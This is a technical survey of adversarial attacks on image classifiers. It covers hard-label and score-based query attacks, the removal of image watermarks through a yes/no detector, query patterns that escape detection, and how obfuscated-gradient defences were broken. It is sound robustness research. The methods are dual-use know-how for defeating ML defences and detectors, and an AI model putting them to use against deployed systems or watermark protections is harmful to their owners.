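Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, trace the distance-based approach to an attack called Opt. For a direction v of length one, let

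g(v) = the smallest r > 0 at which the model misclassifies x + rv.

A binary search can measure g(v), the distance to the boundary along direction v, using only labels. If the boundary is flat, g(v) equals the shortest distance to the boundary divided by the cosine of the angle between v and the boundary's normal, so minimising g turns v towards the normal. In the small network, g is 1.90 along (3, −1) and 1.34 along (1, −2).

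Opt estimates the gradient of g from differences between measured distances, which takes a binary search for every direction it samples. Its successor, Sign-OPT, checks only whether a small random change to v brings the boundary nearer, which takes one query. The attacker queries the point at the old distance g(v) along the changed direction. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is at least as near as before. Sign-OPT typically combines 200 such results, adding the changes that help and subtracting the others, before it updates v and measures the distance again. The calculation is almost the same as HopSkipJump's, since both attacks multiply random directions by signs and add them up.

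*Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, a 2026 paper on optimisation in general, shows that answers to the question "which of these two is better?" are enough to estimate a good direction. Its algorithms use the smallest possible number of comparisons in the standard setting.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can restrict the entries of v to +1 and −1. RayS does this and flips the signs in blocks, from large to small, in the same order as SignHunter. It keeps each flip that brings the boundary nearer. A later attack, ADBA, flips each of two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both resulting directions at the shortest distance found so far. If only one makes the model err, ADBA keeps that one without measuring either direction's distance to the boundary. If both do, it shortens the distance until one of them no longer makes the model err, or until it reaches a limit on the number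 of steps.

For a CIFAR-10 model, about 50 random directions, combined according to the labels they produce at a flat boundary, give an estimate with a cosine of 0.1 to the boundary's normal. Guessing whole lists of signs at random is impractical by comparison. Liu and colleagues prove a bound that calls for about 1.5 × 10¹³ random lists to have an even chance of one with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient. The bound is loose, and a Gaussian approximation puts the number nearer 50 million.

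### SurFree and CGBA

*SurFree* (2021) questions whether the normal is worth estimating when queries are scarce, because the change to the image stops shrinking while an attack collects labels for the estimate. SurFree instead picks a random direction and, treating the boundary as flat, uses its geometry to shrink the change as much as that direction allows.

The random direction and the line from the original image to the current boundary point span a plane, in which a flat boundary appears as a straight line. The point on that line nearest the original is the foot of the perpendicular. By Thales' theorem, the foot lies on the circle whose diameter joins the original to the current boundary point. The label changes at the foot as the attacker moves along the semicircle on the correct side, so a binary search along the arc finds it. The small network has two inputs and therefore only one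 plane, and a single search leads from (2.8, 1.4) to (1.6, 0.8), the nearest boundary point. With thousands of inputs, a random plane contains very little of the boundary's normal, so each search moves the boundary point only slightly closer to the original.

*CGBA* (2023) keeps the semicircle but uses an estimated normal to the decision boundary to choose the plane. It was a response to attacks that search in a straight line along the estimated normal. Such a search may not reduce the perturbation when the boundary is curved, and it can miss a narrow misclassified region. CGBA becomes less efficient as the boundary's curvature increases, so the same paper adds a variant, CGBA-H, for strongly curved boundaries.

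| Attack | New direction | How it returns to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Random | Stays close to it by rejecting bad steps |
| HopSkipJump | Estimated normal | Straight line towards the original |
| SurFree | Random | Semicircle |
| CGBA | Estimated normal | Semicircle |

### How many queries an estimate must receive

SurFree and CGBA differ mainly in whether they estimate the normal, so comparing them is a good way to test how much the estimate helps. Gesny, Giboulot and Furon (2024) did this in *When does gradient estimation improve black-box adversarial attacks?* According to ScioWire's summary, they derived the expected rate at which each attack reduces the size of the change, then used the two rates to calculate Q*(k), the smallest number of estimation queries that makes CGBA's expected distortion lower than SurFree's for the same total number of queries. They also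 ran both attacks on MNIST, along with GeoDA, which relies on the normal alone.

A rough calculation for a flat boundary shows how such a threshold arises. Call the squared sine of the angle between the attacker's current direction and the normal the misalignment. Each semicircle search removes a share of it equal, on average, to the new direction's expected squared cosine with the normal. Suppose a search takes ten queries:

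| Directions sampled per iteration | Share removed | Queries | Share removed per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SurFree) | 1/d | 10 | 0.10/d |
| 1 | 1/d | 11 | 0.09/d |
| 2 | 1.64/d | 12 | 0.14/d |
| 100 | 64/d | 110 | 0.58/d |

One sampled direction is no better than SurFree's random direction and uses an extra query. Two sampled directions already make up for the extra queries they use, and would do so whenever a search takes more than about three queries.

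*Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) applied the 2024 analysis and arrived at the same number. It used CGBA to erase hidden watermarks from 200 images by querying a detector that answers only yes or no. The searches took about ten queries per iteration, so it used two for the estimate. But two is the break-even point, and the calculation above suggests that on a flat boundary, using 100 directions would give about four times as much progress per query. That advantage would shrink on a curved boundary, where the normal changes as the attacker moves, or if the attacker had only enough queries for a few iterations.

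With 2,000 queries per image, CGBA could erase the watermarks of two neural-network systems from every image, but it had to make changes more than five times as large to do the same against Broken-Arrows, an older system without a neural network. This surprised Gesny and Giboulot, because the Broken-Arrows detector fits CGBA's assumption of a flat boundary. Their explanation is that CGBA started farther from the original image for Broken-Arrows than for Videoseal, one of the neural systems, and their theory predicts slow progress after a poor start. Even their white-box attacks had to make changes about ten times as large against Broken-Arrows, so part of the difference is that its boundary is farther from the original image.

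### A better starting direction

Most label-only attacks start from random noise, another image or a list of +1s. Liu and colleagues argue that such starts waste queries, especially when the attacker can make fewer than 100. Their attack, DPAttack, chooses its first direction without querying the target. It splits the image into blocks and uses the discrete cosine transform to express each block as a sum of low- and high-frequency patterns. It then samples a direction from these frequencies, with probabilities based on the image's own frequency content and on how sensitive models are to each frequency band, and transforms the result back into pixels.

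Liu and colleagues prove that this direction has a higher cosine similarity with the sign of the true gradient than random starts do. Any such proof must assume something about how models respond to different frequencies, because the attacker has not yet queried the target. The advantage could disappear on a model that responds to them unusually. In their experiments on ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers and on commercial services, the start was also closer to the decision boundary.

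DPAttack then flips signs as RayS does, but it chooses which signs to flip together by following the pattern of the starting direction. RayS cuts the image into equal blocks, and flipping a block that contains both right and wrong signs gains little because the improvements and losses cancel. DPAttack keeps coherent regions together, which leaves fewer pieces to test. Liu and colleagues prove that this search needs fewer queries than one using equal blocks, and they report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, with the clearest advantage at low query budgets.

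Using fewer queries also makes an attack harder to notice. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright warned in 2019 that a service could treat a burst of similar queries as fraud and filter it out. Blacklight, a defence that detects attacks by tracking past queries, never flagged DPAttack in tests by Liu and colleagues.

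## Can an attack succeed without estimating a gradient at all?

Direct search needs no gradient estimate, because it tries changes to the input and keeps those that help the attack. SimBA, GenAttack and Square Attack, which date from 2018 and 2019, use direct search against models that return scores. They differ mainly in the changes they try.

### One direction at a time

SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, is the simplest of the three. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, start with a fixed set of directions of length one, all at right angles to each other. The attack then repeats three steps:

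1. Pick a direction q at random, never using the same one twice.
2. Add ηq to the image, where η is the step size. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. If it does not fall, try subtracting ηq instead. If that fails too, discard the direction.

Each direction can be one colour value of one pixel, or a low-frequency wave pattern from the discrete cosine transform. Because the directions are at right angles to each other, T accepted steps of size η produce an ℓ2 change of exactly η√T. With Guo and colleagues' step size of 0.2, 400 accepted steps produce a change of 4.

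On ResNet-50, the pixel version of SimBA fooled the model on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged 1,665 queries. The wave version succeeded on 97.8% and averaged 1,283 queries. Guo and colleagues also used SimBA to attack Google Cloud Vision, counting a success when the service's original top three labels disappeared. It succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries each.

Researchers still use SimBA. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes it among its attacks, and *DP-TRAE* (2025) saves queries by changing blocks of neighbouring pixels together.

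### A population of candidates

GenAttack keeps several altered images at once and breeds better ones from them. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, designed it for targeted attacks. It starts with a small population, usually six copies of the original image with different random noise, and builds each new generation as follows:

1. Query the model on every candidate. A candidate's fitness is the log-probability of the target class minus the log of the other classes' combined probability.
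2. Carry the fittest candidate over unchanged.
3. For each remaining place, choose two parents at random, favouring fitter candidates.
4. Create a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other (crossover).
5. Add random noise to some of the child's values (mutation), then clip the result to the perturbation budget.

The table compares GenAttack with ZOO, the coordinate-wise gradient estimator. The query counts are medians over successful targeted attacks.

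| Model | GenAttack success | GenAttack queries | ZOO success | ZOO queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| Inception v3 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

These ratios are weak evidence about search in general, because ZOO needed many queries to estimate a gradient. Alzantot and colleagues also compared GenAttack with the NES attack, for which they reported a median of 14,737 queries on Inception v3, about a third more than GenAttack's. But Ilyas and colleagues reported 11,550 for NES at the same ℓ∞ budget, which is only about 4% more than GenAttack's.

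Much of GenAttack's efficiency on large images came from reducing the number of unknowns. It searched over a smaller noise image and enlarged it before adding it to the picture. It also reduced the mutations when progress stalled. Without these two changes, it took a median of 97,493 queries on Inception v3.

### Random squares

Square Attack proposes much larger changes. In the ℓ∞ version by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, the first query covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting a colour channel up or down by ε. The attack then repeats three steps:

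1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original pixel values, choosing the sign at random.
3. Query the model, and keep the new square if the margin loss rises.

On a 224 by 224 image, the squares start 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 pixels in the last part of a 10,000-query run. Throughout the run, the attack changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, except where that would take the pixel outside its valid range.

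Andriushchenko and colleagues tested untargeted attacks with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Query counts are averages over successful attacks:

| Attack | Inception v3 failures | Inception v3 queries | ResNet-50 failures | ResNet-50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 3.4% | 957 | 1.4% | 727 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 0.1% | 129 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 73 |

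On a third network, VGG-16, Square Attack needed a median of one query, so at least half of its successful attacks succeeded with the opening stripes alone, before the search had received any feedback.

The shape of the proposals strongly affects how many queries the attack needs. On ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one sign per colour channel in each square reduced it to 73.

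Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to the small filters in convolutional networks. A 10 by 10 square contains 64 complete 3 by 3 windows, while a 25 by 4 rectangle with the same area contains only 46. A square can therefore change a filter's entire input at more positions.

The ℓ2 results were closer. With a budget of 5, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images on Inception v3 and the bandit attack on 9.8%. The wave version of SimBA failed on 35.5%, much more than the results in its own paper would suggest, although those came from a different network and had no fixed ℓ2 budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA takes only small steps and cannot undo a poor one, because every later step is at right angles to it.

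Square Attack is still used to test robustness as part of AutoAttack, which Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) and Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) both used. AutoAttack's combined score does not measure Square Attack's individual contribution. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, describes random search and gradient estimation as the two common approaches to such attacks.

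### Does a search follow the gradient anyway?

In *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Lindqvist and Izmailov (2020) wrote that "All state-of-the-art adversarial attacks are gradient-based" and concluded that a defence could counter every attack by targeting the gradients. Their examples include ZOO, which estimates gradients, but omit SimBA, GenAttack and Square Attack, which were already published.

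Later papers made weaker claims. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) described most current attacks as gradient-based and conceded that a different kind of attack might defeat its defence. *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Lindqvist, 2022) acknowledged random search as an alternative and tested Square Attack, which left an undefended ResNet-50 with 4.9% accuracy.

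Taken literally, the 2020 claim is wrong, because Square Attack neither computes a gradient nor estimates one. But a search might still succeed only because the steps it keeps tend to point along the gradient. On a nearly linear loss, this is exactly what happens. Suppose the attacker tries a random step v of length one and keeps it only if the loss rises:

1. The loss changes by g·v. In d dimensions this is roughly Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖g‖/√d.
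2. The average size of such a change, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) ‖g‖/√d.
3. Half of the proposals lower the loss, so the attacker discards them and gains nothing. The average gain per proposal is therefore half the average size, or

‖g‖ / √(2πd).

For Inception v3, this gain is about 1/1,300 of the gain from a step of the same length along the gradient. It comes entirely from the step's correlation with the gradient.

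*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) derives an equivalent formula for random changes to a network's weights. It proves that, in the limit of very small changes, keeping only those that do not raise the loss is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. The proof does not depend on what the variables represent, so it also applies to an attacker who changes the inputs and reverses the sign of the loss.

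SimBA is even closer to gradient estimation, because its total change to the input is a rough estimate of the gradient, although it isn't designed to be one. The change is a sum of random directions, each multiplied by +1 or −1, whichever helped. HopSkipJump uses the same kind of sum to estimate the normal to a decision boundary. On a linear loss with d input dimensions, SimBA's total change after trying n directions has a typical cosine of √(2n/(πd)) with the gradient. For 1,000 directions on Inception v3, this is 0.049, compared with 0.061 for an estimate that uses the exact slopes along the same number of directions.

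Measurements by Guo and colleagues partly support this linear account. When they chose the better sign for each random direction, the average fall in the correct class's probability was almost proportional to the step size. If the function were exactly linear, one sign would always help unless the slope was zero. In their test, one sign helped for 98% of wave directions but only 73% of single-pixel directions, so the linear account is incomplete even for an ordinary network.

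The convergence proof for Square Attack also relies on the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that random search on a smooth function reaches points where the gradient is arbitrarily small if the proposals have a large enough average overlap with any given direction. The proof covers a variant that gives every pixel in the square its own random sign, but not the faster attack with one sign per colour channel.

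### Where the local slope misleads

These arguments assume that the loss is smooth and the steps are small. Larger steps can succeed where following the local slope fails. For example, in the small network with ε = 1.2, PGD from the original input gets stuck at the corner (−0.2, 0.8).

Now suppose the attacker starts at any corner of the allowed square, flips one coordinate at a time to its opposite limit, and keeps any flip that raises the score:

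| Corner | Score |
|---|---|
| (2.2, 3.2) | −4.3 |
| (−0.2, 3.2) | −3.1 |
| (−0.2, 0.8) | −0.7 |
| (2.2, 0.8) | 0.9 |

This search always reaches (2.2, 0.8) after at most three successful flips. At the corner where PGD gets stuck, the gradient favours lowering the first input, but raising it by 2.4 fools the model.

*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a one-dimensional function with a similar trap, 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)². An attacker who climbs from the left in small steps stops at x = −1, where the value is 1, but the function's maximum is about 5.8, near x = 1.37. From x = −1, a random step of up to 2 in either direction reaches a higher value a quarter of the time.

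### A loss shaped like a staircase

A staircase-shaped loss shows how search can succeed without any information from the gradient. Suppose the loss is x rounded down to a whole number, the attack starts at x = 0.5, and the model errs once x reaches 3. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so backpropagation gives the attacker no direction.

Suppose a search tries +1 or −1 at random and keeps only changes that raise the loss. Starting from 0.5, it moves to 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. On average, half of its proposals go the wrong way, so it takes six queries. The local gradient is zero at every point it visits, so the search cannot be following it.

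However, the search works only if its steps are large enough. At x = 0.5, a step of 0.1 in either direction leaves the loss unchanged, so the search never moves. A finite difference with h = 0.1 fails for the same reason. With h = 1, the finite difference works, because the loss is 1 at x = 1.5 and −1 at x = −0.5, which gives a slope of 1.

This is because smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 turns the staircase into a ramp with a slope of about 0.99 at the starting point. With σ = 0.1, the slope there is only about 0.00003. So an attacker who estimates the gradient can succeed on a function that has no useful gradient, provided the queries are far enough apart.

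A search can even succeed with steps too short to reveal a slope, if it also keeps changes that leave the loss the same. With steps of ±0.1, it moves randomly along each flat section until it crosses an edge, then rejects any step that lowers the loss. It reaches x = 3 in about 300 queries on average. This works because there are only two directions to try. In thousands of dimensions, a random walk across a flat region could take far too long, so a practical attack needs steps large enough to change the loss.

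### Models without a useful gradient

Boosted decision trees have the same kind of loss. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an input value exceeds a threshold, and ends at a fixed score. The model adds the scores of many trees, so its output is constant until some input value crosses a threshold. Lindqvist (2023) explains in *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* that the usual gradient-based attacks do not apply to these models, but several other kinds do.

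The Cube attack changes a random subset of the inputs and keeps the change if the model's margin for the correct class shrinks. LT-Attack uses the structure of a tree ensemble to run a greedy search. It is thousands of times faster than an exact method based on integer programming and finds smaller changes than label-only attacks. Both LT-Attack and the exact method require full knowledge of the model, so even a white-box attacker may have no use for backpropagation.

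For boosted trees that split only once, an attacker can find the most damaging change exactly, without a random search. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how to do this within an ℓ∞ limit. Each tree depends on one input feature, so the attacker can treat the features separately. For each feature, the attacker checks every interval within reach on which the trees' combined output is constant, and chooses the most damaging one. With T trees, this takes time at most proportional to T log T. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard for deeper trees, which combine several features.

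Processing images before classifying them can also remove a neural network's useful gradient. Alzantot and colleagues removed three of the eight bits from each colour value, leaving 32 levels about 0.03 apart. GenAttack still succeeded on 95% of ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, while ZOO succeeded on 8%. Against JPEG compression, GenAttack succeeded on 89% with a budget of 0.15, and ZOO succeeded on none.

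Alzantot and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that GenAttack doesn't need gradients, but step size is at least as plausible an explanation. ZOO estimates slopes by changing colour values by 0.0001, which is usually too little to alter a value after rounding, whereas GenAttack's noise can move it to another level. They did not test an estimator with larger steps, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

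### Drawing the line between estimation and search

Suya and colleagues, who surveyed 164 attacks, class an attack as gradient estimation if it updates the image with an approximate gradient. They call this approach "illogical" for non-differentiable models, but leave open whether a differentiable approximation would help. The staircase suggests their view is too strict, and Lindqvist's 2023 paper cites attacks that approximate a gradient for boosted trees.

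Researchers disagree about how to classify some attacks. *BlackboxBench* (2023) classes SimBA and Square Attack as random search, while *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes score-based attacks, including Square Attack, as approximating information such as the loss gradient.

SignHunter is even harder to classify. Andriushchenko and colleagues group it with the earlier Parsimonious attack, which also tries changes of +ε and −ε on smaller and smaller parts of the image. But Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly present SignHunter as a way of estimating gradient signs, while *BlackboxBench* lists the Parsimonious attack under random search.

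Suya and colleagues conclude that, for neural networks, gradient estimation works better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change. Search tends to work better within a fixed budget, especially an ℓ∞ one. Square Attack's lead was much larger under the ℓ∞ budget than under the ℓ2 one, which fits this pattern. A likely reason is that successful ℓ∞ changes usually push nearly every pixel to its limit, so the attacker can search among large, simple changes without knowing how steeply the loss changes with each pixel.

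They also compared the two approaches when the model returns only its top class and that class's score. They adapted Square Attack to this setting and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. The adapted Square Attack did significantly better than the NES version as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, a direct search that uses only the label, beat it at most query counts.

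## When do gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones?

An attacker with white-box access can do everything an attacker with less access can, including running Square Attack or SPSA on their own copy of the model, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best query attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

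A particular gradient-based attack can still fail where a gradient-free one succeeds. In the small network with ε = 1.2, PGD from the original input fails even though the network has no defence, while flipping one coordinate at a time succeeds. Such cases seem to be rare on trained networks. When Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD reduced its accuracy to 47% and SPSA to 51%. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images.

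If a gradient-free attack wins by a wide margin, the usual reason is gradient masking: adversarial inputs exist nearby, but the model's gradients do not lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
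- The attack fails on some inputs even with an unlimited budget, which would let it replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial inputs that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger ε does not make the attack succeed more often.

They use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and distinguish three kinds.

### Shattered gradients

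A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative or because of numerical error. Suppose the owner of the small network rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.5 before classifying them. Tiny changes to the inputs at (1, 2) then have no effect on the output, so backpropagation returns zero there.

The attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and skip it in the backward pass. This gives the original gradient, (−0.038, −0.076). A sign step with ε = 0.5 then leads to (0.5, 1.5), which rounding does not change. The loss rises from 0.079 to 0.160, as it did without the defence. Central differences also work if the step is long enough. With h = 0.1 they return zero, but with h = 0.5 the estimated slope for x₂ is −0.078, close to the true −0.076.

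Athalye and colleagues call the first method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a defence that applies a preprocessing function r before the classifier f, with r(x) close to x, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(r(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at r(x).

If r(x) is not close to x, the attacker can choose another smooth function that resembles r and differentiate that instead. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass must still use r. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

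The first of these was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors had tested it with an attack designed for such codes, which left a CIFAR-10 model with 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA used a ramp in place of each jump from 0 to 1 and reduced accuracy to 0%.

Combining the encoding with adversarial training appeared to raise accuracy under attack to 80%. But in the original results, adversarial inputs made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did, which is one of the warning signs. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the model had trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

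### Random gradients

Some defences change the input or the network at random on every run, so the attacker gets a different gradient each time. Suppose a defence chooses with equal probability between two versions of a model, whose input gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 1). To raise the average loss, the attacker should follow the average gradient, (1, 1). A sign step based on a single run moves the first coordinate the wrong way half the time. Averaging the gradients from ten runs reduces this to about 5% of the time.

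Averaging works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation. They used it against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units in every layer, and whose inventors had tested it only with single-step attacks. Ten gradients per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

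Another defence randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. Its inventors tested it with attacks optimised against a small fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack by sampling new patterns during optimisation. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

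Uesato and colleagues broke the same defence using a single random pattern per step, reducing accuracy from 36% to 1% with a smaller perturbation limit of 2/255. The errors in the separate gradients largely cancel over many steps, so the attacker can average across steps as well as within them.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence may also clean the image in a long loop before classifying it. Backpropagation then multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 100 steps, the gradient shrinks to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size if each step halves it, and grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷ if each step multiplies it by 1.5. Gradients this small or large are of little use to an attacker, especially after rounding errors.

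The attacker can get around this by searching only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged. Suppose the loop moves every input to the nearest point on the line x₁ = x₂. Points already on the line do not move, so the attacker writes the input as (z, z) and differentiates the classifier with respect to z, without going through the loop. In general, the attacker needs a differentiable function h whose outputs the defence does not change, and then sets x = h(z) and optimises over z.

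A gradient-based attack is harder when the defence does not work exactly as described. Defense-GAN uses a generative network, which produces realistic images from lists of numbers, and replaces each input with the closest image it can find among the network's outputs. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among those outputs. A perfect search would have left these images unchanged, but the actual search altered them often enough to spoil the attack. They then switched to BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of the images.

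### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within the budgets the original papers set, the researchers' attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

| Defence | Kind of masking | Data | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
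| Detection by distance to neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

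The budgets differ between rows, so the table is not a ranking of the defences. Unlike the other attacks, the one on the detector (second row) did not need to repair any gradients. It ignored the detector and produced adversarial images that the original classifier misclassified with high confidence, and these also got past the detector.

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same year, partly by avoiding backpropagation altogether. They used SPSA on two of the defences:

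- JPEG compression, one of the image transformations, kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet against inputs made for the undefended model. SPSA reduced this to 0%.
- PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones. It kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against inputs made for the undefended network, and 10% against SPSA.

The second result is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues obtained with BPDA at almost the same budget, although the two teams used different methods and different versions of PixelDefend. This agreement makes it unlikely that either figure depends on a quirk of one attack.

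Uesato and colleagues did not need SPSA for every defence they tested. The high-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans images before classification, had won a public competition against attackers who did not know which defence they faced. It kept 75% accuracy against inputs made for the undefended classifier. But the denoiser is differentiable, so they ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The earlier attack had failed because its gradients did not account for the denoiser.

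### What a gradient-free check can miss

Evaluators now often run a gradient-free attack alongside PGD and look for gradient masking if the gradient-free attack does better. Failing to beat PGD does not rule out masking. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a range of CIFAR-10 models with several attacks. The table shows accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | No attack | One sign step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
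|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial training with one large step | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping during training | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The second model classifies images better after a one-step attack than before it. Its loss rises steeply close to the original image and then falls again, so a full-length step goes past the peak. PGD, which takes shorter steps, breaks the model completely. Gomes therefore adds a large gap between a reasonable one-step attack and stronger attacks to the list of warning signs.

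A model trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of weight updates, passes the gradient-free check because SPSA leaves it with far more accuracy than PGD does, as expected when a model has useful gradients. Yet AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. On the last two models, SPSA lowers accuracy by only half a point more than PGD, but both attacks overestimate robustness by about 30 points compared with AutoAttack.

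One reason for such failures is that SPSA and PGD often use the same loss. For example, multiplying the small network's output weights by 100 flattens its cross-entropy loss around the original input, so the gradient SPSA estimates from queries is no more useful than the one PGD gets from backpropagation. Switching to the margin loss fixes both attacks.

SPSA may also be too weak. Gomes ran it for 15 steps with 256 samples per step, which is modest for images with 3,072 inputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend adapting attacks to the defence being tested, because the default settings of existing attacks come from work on older defences. Athalye and colleagues suggest running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

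### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide an example of unintended gradient masking in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards. Each action was naming a class, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. During training, half of the guesses were completely random, to make the model explore.

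On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. It lost only about two points of accuracy on clean images. Other attacks gave a different picture:

| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement | Ordinary, adversarial training | Reinforcement, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
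| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% | 1.44% | 8.49% |
| Auto-PGD | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

Zou and colleagues attribute the 56% to small gradients that keep changing direction. During PGD on the ordinary network, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.8. On the network trained by reinforcement learning, it was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the one before. The gradients were also about a sixth as long. This probably matters less than their direction, because this version of PGD rescales every gradient to the same length before taking a step.

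The table shows that most of the apparent robustness is an artefact of the ℓ2 attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so if none changes by more than 16/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most (16/255) × √3072, or about 3.5. The first row permits a length of 7, which includes every change allowed in the third row. Since the attack in the third row leaves 4.18% accuracy, the true robust accuracy in the first row cannot be higher than that, assuming both tests used the same network and images. A perfect attack would therefore have broken more than nine-tenths of the images that survived PGD.

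By the same reasoning, the ordinary network's true accuracy at that ℓ2 budget is at most 0.29%, so the real gap between the two networks is at most about four points, rather than 51.

Another of the warning signs is that the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy fell only from 71.17% to 65.52% as the ℓ2 budget rose sevenfold, from 0.5 to 3.5. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 53.86% to 14.26% over the same range.

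The figure for Square Attack, the last of AutoAttack's four parts, is probably the accuracy after all four attacks, and Auto-PGD had already broken most of the images. The figures never rise from one part to the next, as happens when each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones. Zou and colleagues do not state which norm AutoAttack used, but its results are close to those of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If that was the norm, a change of norm would explain the fall from 56% to 17% at least as well as a stronger attack does.

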